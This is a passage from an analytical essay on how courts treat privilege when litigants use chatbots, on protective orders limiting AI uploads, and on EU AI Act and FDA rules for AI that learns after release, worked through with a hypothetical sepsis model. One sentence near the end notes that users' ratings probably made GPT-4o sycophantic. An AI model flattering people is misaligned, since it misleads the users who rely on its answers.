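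They object to the second ground because law firms and their clients already keep privileged files on other companies' servers. Doing so doesn't waive privilege if the company takes reasonable steps to keep the files confidential. The ABA's Formal Opinion 477R accepted a similar principle in 2017, allowing lawyers to send client information over the internet if they take reasonable care. Curl and Kshirsagar write that Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so Rakoff's reasoning could endanger any document that a client drafts online. They also cite a 2024 decision by the federal appeals court above Rakoff's, which held that Google's terms of service did not end a user's reasonable expectation of privacy in his email.

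The comparison is persuasive about storage and disclosure but weaker about training, since Google says it won't train on data from work accounts without permission, whereas Anthropic now trains on consumers' chats unless they turn it off. Curl and Kshirsagar acknowledge that training may be a difference, and say it is an open question whether a model memorising a document would count as disclosure.

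Their advice to stop at the first ground also leaves one of Heppner's arguments unanswered. His lawyers had suggested in passing that the documents contained information they had given him. That information was privileged when he received it, so a court can't reject the argument just because Claude isn't a lawyer. It has to decide whether he gave up the privilege by typing the information into Claude. Rakoff held in a footnote that he did, "just as if he had shared it with any other third party". The cloud comparison matters most here, because a client who pastes the same information into an online word processor would not normally expect to lose the privilege.

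Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company makes AI for courts, also compared Claude to an online word processor. They argued that sharing a secret with a person waives privilege because the person might testify about it, be forced to produce it or choose to reveal it, and that Claude can't do these things. They added that no human reads a privileged communication during training.

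In *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026) defend Rakoff's ruling against its critics. They quote Anthropic's policy of January 2026, under which the company trains on consumers' chats "unless users opt out", and cite studies by Carlini, Nasr, Ahmed and their colleagues in which models reproduced training text. They argue that if a user typed in an unusual combination of names, places and events, a later model might repeat it to somebody else. They call this a theoretical possibility and concede that the risk may be small enough to be reasonable, but doubt that it is "literally zero".

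The possibility is real, but it does little to support the ruling. The January policy came after Heppner's chats, and the studies recovered web pages and books, not chats used for training. Confidentiality also can't require zero risk, or no email could be privileged. But Langan and colleagues are right to question McCormack and Klapper's assurance that no human reads the text, because some companies have people review chats, and a reviewer could testify.

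Langan and colleagues have a better defence of another part of the ruling, which concerns the work product doctrine. This doctrine protects material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that Heppner's reports didn't qualify because no lawyer had asked for them. Langan and colleagues argue that the appeals court had applied that condition in criminal cases for 23 years and that Rakoff was bound to follow it, which doesn't depend on how Claude is built.

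### "Tools, not persons"

On the day that Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's exchanges with ChatGPT. Sohyon Warner was suing a former employer without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) denied the request because it came too late and asked for irrelevant material, and wrote that the work product doctrine protected the material anyway.

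The company argued that Warner had waived the protection by using ChatGPT. Patti answered that chatbots are "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". Patti says little here about OpenAI's role, much like the people who left OpenAI out of their drawings of hotel bookings. The answer still holds, because a party waives work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes it likely to reach one. Even if OpenAI stored Warner's chats and trained on them, her former employer would be very unlikely to receive her notes from ChatGPT.

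The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose than work-product protection, and Patti cited a case in which voluntary disclosure to any third party was enough to lose it. Warner's lawsuit was also civil, and the federal rules for civil cases protect material that a party prepares without a lawyer. A client who asks Claude about a contract when no lawsuit is in prospect couldn't rely on *Warner*.

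### Orders about an opponent's documents

In a lawsuit, each side must usually give the other its relevant documents, a process called discovery. Courts issue protective orders to limit what the recipients may do with these documents, and judges increasingly include rules on AI in the orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026). An early example is the order in *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, a Minnesota case from July 2025, which forbids the parties to upload confidential data to any generative AI platform. Law360's *4 Emerging Approaches to AI Protective Order Language* points out that this treats a consumer chatbot the same as a business product whose contract rules out training. The ban applies whether or not the platform trains on the data, because the clause treats the upload itself as a disclosure.

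Two orders from March 2026 are more selective. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a case in the federal district court in Kansas, people living within three miles of a chemical plant allege that its emissions poisoned the air. According to Paul, Weiss, an earlier order in the case had allowed secure, private AI tools for confidential documents and limited any training of those tools to that lawsuit. This rule is more precise than the ABA's. It directly addresses the risk that one party's information will reach somebody else, by letting a tool learn from the documents only if the result stays within the case.

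On 25 March, Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell extended the restrictions to all discovery documents, including those not marked confidential. The residents had objected that the change would raise their costs, according to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026). Berman and Copeland's *Can 'Non-Confidential' Discovery Materials be Uploaded?* (2026) reports that the court's main reasons were that open AI tools may keep the documents, train on them, and make it impossible to delete or retrieve them. The court also cited American and European privacy law, according to Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026).

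Getting documents back matters particularly in discovery, because a party that hands over a privileged document by mistake can often demand its return. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* reports the court's concern that once data has been incorporated into a model, nobody can practically retrieve it. That is true of data in the model's weights, but uploading a document doesn't put it there. Until the provider trains on the document, it is a file that the provider can delete. The stronger reason for the order is that the residents can't make the provider delete the file unless a contract gives them that right.

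It's harder to see why this should apply to documents that aren't confidential. According to Sidley, the court reasoned that companies hand over huge amounts of largely irrelevant material in a case like this, and that they might hand over less or black out more if their opponents could put all of it into public AI tools. This prediction could be correct even if the companies' fear of chatbots is exaggerated.

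The second order concerns Archie Morgan, who was suing a former employer in Colorado without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, agreed with Patti that using a chatbot doesn't automatically waive the protection for a litigant's own notes, even though she accepted that public chatbots collect data for training. She asked whether everyone with a Gmail account had given up all rights to confidentiality. But she also barred Morgan from putting his opponent's confidential documents into mainstream chatbots, and ordered him to name any AI tool he had already used with them. These rulings are consistent because a litigant's right to take risks with his own secrets doesn't extend to other people's.

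Morgan had offered to avoid any service whose terms allowed training or human review, but Dominguez Braswell found this insufficient. Her order requires a contract that prohibits the provider from "storing or using inputs to train or improve its model" and from disclosing them to third parties unless disclosure is essential to the service. The contract must also let the user delete the documents. The order therefore addresses all three concerns: training, logging and disclosure.

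The words about storing could forbid all storage or only storage for training. Most business accounts would fail under the first reading, because providers commonly keep prompts for a while to detect abuse, but many would pass under the second. The second reading seems more likely, since a right to delete documents would be pointless if the provider could never store them.

Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that the order would rule out most, if not all, free and low-cost chatbots, and that a person without a lawyer probably couldn't afford an account that met its terms. Morgan could instead run an open-weight model on his own computer. But the order permits an AI platform only if a contract restricts its provider, and Morgan would have no such contract with the developer of a free model. He might therefore have to ask the court whether he could use one, even though it would be the safest tool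 available to him.

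## Laws written for AI that keeps learning: the EU AI Act and the FDA

The ABA's term "self-learning" fits few of the tools that lawyers use. The European Union's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices also contain provisions about AI that keeps learning after its release, but the drafting history suggests that legislators did not share the popular belief about chatbots. Most of the provisions go back to proposals from 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and they cover systems that learn in use without implying that all AI does.

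### "Adaptiveness" in the EU's definition

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which Article 3(1) defines as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities" that let a system's behaviour change while in use.

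The word "may" in the definition makes the ability to learn after release optional, though someone who skims it could conclude that AI systems normally learn from their users. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), published in February and formally issued in July, describe this ability as "facultative and thus not a decisive condition". A chatbot with fixed weights is therefore as much an AI system as one that retrains itself every night. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it is hard to see how a court could read "may" differently.

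The word "infers" could also mislead, because engineers use "inference" to mean running a finished model. The Commission reads the Act's term more broadly, to include the building phase, when training derives a model from data. A system can therefore meet this part of the definition through learning that ended before anyone used it.

The guidelines are less clear about simple software. They exclude some systems because of their limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". That phrase more likely refers to responding to new inputs in ways that no programmer spelled out than to learning after release, which would contradict the passage on "may".

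Adaptiveness was a late addition to the Act's definition of an AI system. The first draft, the European Commission's *COM Proposal 2021-04-21* (2021), defined an AI system as software built with certain listed techniques and able to generate outputs for human-defined objectives. The versions that the EU's member states and the European Parliament adopted in 2022 and 2023 didn't mention adaptiveness either. The idea came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose AI principles many governments follow. The OECD had said in its 2019 definition that AI systems vary in their autonomy, and in November 2023 it added that they also vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment". The EU's negotiators agreed on the Act a month later and adopted most of the new wording.

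By then ChatGPT was a year old, so the popular belief could in principle have influenced the phrase. But the OECD wrote that systems vary, which is true. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum gives two examples of a kind that existed long before ChatGPT, a speech recogniser that adapts to one person's voice and a music service that adapts to a listener's taste.

### Feedback loops and planned changes

The Act's specific duties on learning apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring or marking exams, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessment. A general chatbot isn't usually high-risk, so these duties would seldom apply to ChatGPT even if it learned while in use.

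Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Providers must also mitigate any loops that remain.

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", so a system that kept learning might need a new assessment every day. Article 43 avoids this by exempting changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the documents for the first assessment.

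Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after selling them. One reason given in Recital 155 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) is the risk from systems that "continue to 'learn'" once on the market. The quotation marks around "learn" are in the original, so the drafters seem to have been wary of the word.

The Commission's 2021 draft already contained the feedback-loop duty and the exemption for planned changes in much the same form. It appeared 19 months before ChatGPT, so these provisions can't have been a reaction to fears about what ChatGPT did with people's confidential information.

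None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and a year later for products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

### American definitions

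The US defence authorisation act for 2019 gives five alternative definitions of AI, which Congress has reused in later laws on the government's own AI. The first covers a system that performs tasks in unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, "or that can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets".

This is closer to the folk theory than anything in the EU's definition, because "experience" sounds like what happens to a chatbot when people talk to it. But the definition doesn't specify when the learning happens, and "exposed to data sets" is a fair description of training. Because of the word "or", a system can also qualify without learning at all. Another of the five alternatives covers software that solves tasks requiring human-like communication, which describes a chatbot with fixed weights well enough.

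The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 instead follows the OECD's 2019 wording, which defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The Act mentions learning only in a separate definition of machine learning, as the ability to "automatically learn and improve on the basis of data or experience". A regulator using any of these definitions would still have to find out whether a particular product learns from its users.

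### Locked and adaptive medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease. In April 2019 it published a discussion paper that distinguished "locked" from "adaptive" algorithms. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use, while an adaptive one changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. The FDA noted that the AI devices it had authorised up to then were typically locked.

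Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA's AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* distinguishes locked from adaptive algorithms only by whether they change after deployment. That works for most software that reads X-rays, but less well for language models. A chatbot with fixed weights isn't adaptive, but it doesn't quite fit the FDA's definition of locked either, because it can give different results for the same input.

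The FDA's main concern was how to handle updates. A maker must generally seek new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Each retraining of a model could count as such a change, so a maker might leave a mediocre model in use to avoid another application. In its 2019 paper, the FDA therefore proposed a "predetermined change control plan", which lets the maker get certain future changes approved along with the device.

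The FDA began authorising such plans as early as 2020, before Congress had expressly provided for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under it, a maker doesn't need a new application for a change consistent with an approved plan.

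FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out the details in final guidance. The FDA's August 2025 version is the current one. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes that the maker intends to make
- a protocol for retraining, testing and releasing each new version, with the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

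The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker that wants to make other changes, or can't follow its own protocol, will probably need a new authorisation. The law also prevents gradual changes from becoming the new standard unnoticed. A company that seeks clearance because its product resembles an existing device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not one later updated under a plan.

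The guidance is more useful than the division into locked and adaptive because it covers the features of each change separately. A maker has to specify whether people take part in each update or software installs it automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The maker must also state whether all hospitals will get the same update or each will get its own, and how often updates will come. They can come anywhere from once a year or less, for a device that is "primarily 'locked'", to continuously.

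No public count seems to exist of authorised devices that learn in use. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, gives a total for all AI devices, including those that never change. A guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that only "a small fraction" have change plans. This weak evidence suggests an upper limit, because a device that kept changing in ways that mattered to patients would need a plan or a new application for every change. Many makers with plans presumably retrain their models by hand, so the number of devices that learn automatically is probably very small. Consistent with this, the FDA calls automatic updates "an evolving area", says it "will consider" plans for them, and advises makers to talk to it first.

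### Devices built on language models

Generative AI gave the FDA a different reason to worry about change. In a 2024 briefing for its advisers, *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency observed that such products may rely on models "meant to change rapidly and often", and that the company selling a device usually isn't the one that developed the model. A hospital's tool may therefore behave differently after the model's developer releases a new version. Staff could think the tool had learned from them, even if the developer had never received any data from the hospital.

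On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper covers changes that occur when the maker retrains a device, the developer updates the underlying model, or someone alters the device's prompts or the way it retrieves stored text. The FDA is considering responses that range from having the maker record a change in its own files to requiring authorisation beforehand, with change plans as one option.

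It also asked how device makers could detect changes made by the model's developer. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A developer might also voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about a model, and device makers could then refer to that information in their applications.

The FDA raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards. The monitoring could include rerunning tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the device's answers. This makes sense for a model that changes often, because testing before release provides little evidence about later versions. But patients would bear more of the risk if the monitoring were poor.

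FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether existing law would allow the approaches it discusses. The FDA has received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. For now, makers of devices built on language models have to work with the general device rules and the guidance on change plans.

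### A hospital model retrained every month

Suppose a company sells hospitals a language model that reads emergency patients' notes and recommends who needs an urgent test for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each month the company retrains it on doctors' corrections and patients' test results. Assume that both the EU and the FDA treat it as a medical device, and that it is high-risk under the AI Act. (In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to them directly. The example leaves that proposal aside.)

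Retraining could make the model worse for some patients. Imagine 1,000 patients who speak the doctors' language and 1,000 who need an interpreter, with 50 cases of sepsis in each group. The second group's notes are shorter, so the model flags 40 cases in the first group but 25 in the second. If doctors test only the patients it flags, the month's records will show sepsis in 4% of the first group and 2.5% of the second, although the true rate is 5% in both. A model trained on these records would give patients who need interpreters lower risk scores and might flag even fewer of them the next month.

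Article 15 describes this sort of loop. One remedy is to test a random tenth of the patients whom the model doesn't flag. On average, that would find 1 of the 10 missed cases in the first group and 2.5 of the 25 in the second. Multiplying by ten gives the true totals, on average, and the company can use them to correct the training data. But it would need the hospital's cooperation, because only the hospital can order the extra tests.

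Article 15 may not apply, however. The Act's preamble describes systems that continue to learn as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". The company's engineers retrain and release this model themselves, and its weights stay fixed for the rest of the month, so the company could argue that the model doesn't continue to learn. Winning that argument would make little difference, because Article 10, on training data, separately requires providers to look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

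Article 43 would let the company retrain each month without a new assessment if it had described the changes in advance and stayed within them. The FDA would allow much the same under a change plan. The plan might specify monthly retraining on one kind of data and a minimum share of sepsis cases that every new version must catch. If a version missed the target, the company couldn't release it under the plan. The company would probably need a new authorisation to extend the model to children if the plan didn't include this.

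The FDA recommends that test data be independent of the training data and generally come from different hospitals. This would catch many problems, but not necessarily the loop. If the other hospitals also tested only the patients the model flagged, their records would have the same gap, and the model could pass while missing half the cases among patients with interpreters.

### The same model with a memory

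Now suppose the company never changes the weights but adds product memory. After each visit, the software saves a short note about the patient and inserts it into the context at the next visit. The table compares the two versions.

| Rule | Retrained monthly | Fixed weights with memory |
|---|---|---|
| EU definition of an AI system | Met | Met |
| Feedback loops (Article 15) | Probably applies, though the company could argue otherwise | Arguably applies, because saved outputs become inputs |
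| New EU assessment (Article 43) | Not for changes planned in advance | Not for saving a note; possibly for redesigning the memory |
| FDA authorisation | Needed before sale | Needed before sale |
| FDA change plan | Needed to avoid a new application for each significant update | Probably not needed for saving a note |

The weights are easier to regulate than the memory because the company can test each new set before releasing it, whereas notes accumulate at the hospital without any release. If the company described the memory in its original application, then saving a note is presumably part of how the FDA authorised the device to work. But after a year of saving notes, the device may behave differently from how it did when tested with an empty memory. The periodic testing the FDA is considering could reveal this if the testers included real notes.

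Article 15 was written with retraining in mind, but its wording also fits software memory well. Suppose a model classifies a patient as anxious and low-risk, and the software saves that assessment. When the patient returns two days later with a fever, the model receives the assessment as part of the patient's history and again recommends waiting. A biased output has become an input, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

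A company could object that the system hasn't learned anything, because the model would give the same range of answers to anyone with the same notes. That describes the model well, but the Act regulates the whole system, and from the hospital's point of view the system now treats the same symptoms differently because of an earlier visit. The Commission's guidelines describe adaptiveness in terms of a system's behaviour and don't mention weights, which favours counting this system as adaptive. No court seems to have decided the point.

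### Whether the rules came too early

The obvious criticism of these rules is that they were written for products that hardly anyone sold. The FDA proposed a regime for adaptive algorithms when the devices it had authorised were typically locked, and seven years later the number that learn automatically still seems to be tiny. The EU included adaptiveness in its definition of an AI system, then had to explain that this doesn't affect which systems qualify. Such language can also mislead people. For example, a lawyer who reads "self-learning capabilities" in the AI Act's preamble might understandably think that chatbots have them.

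The usual reply is that legislators should plan for technology that doesn't exist yet. Later practice somewhat supports this. Cursor now retrains coding models within hours on data from their use, and users' ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. But although legislators and regulators anticipated these practices, their rules don't cover them here, because neither product is a medical device or normally a high-risk system.

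The case for the FDA's change plans is stronger, because they also help makers whose devices don't learn on their own. A company that retrains its model by hand once a year can use a plan, and the FDA was approving plans within a year of proposing the idea. The EU's exemption for planned changes should be useful in the same way once the high-risk duties begin. Even if Article 15's rule on continued learning turns out to be unnecessary, it requires nothing of providers whose systems don't learn in use.

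Both regimes have more trouble with changes that a device's maker doesn't control. If the sepsis company rents its model from OpenAI, it can't describe next spring's version in an application it files today. The company could insist on a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one, but a developer that retires its models every year or two may not agree to keep an old one available for long.
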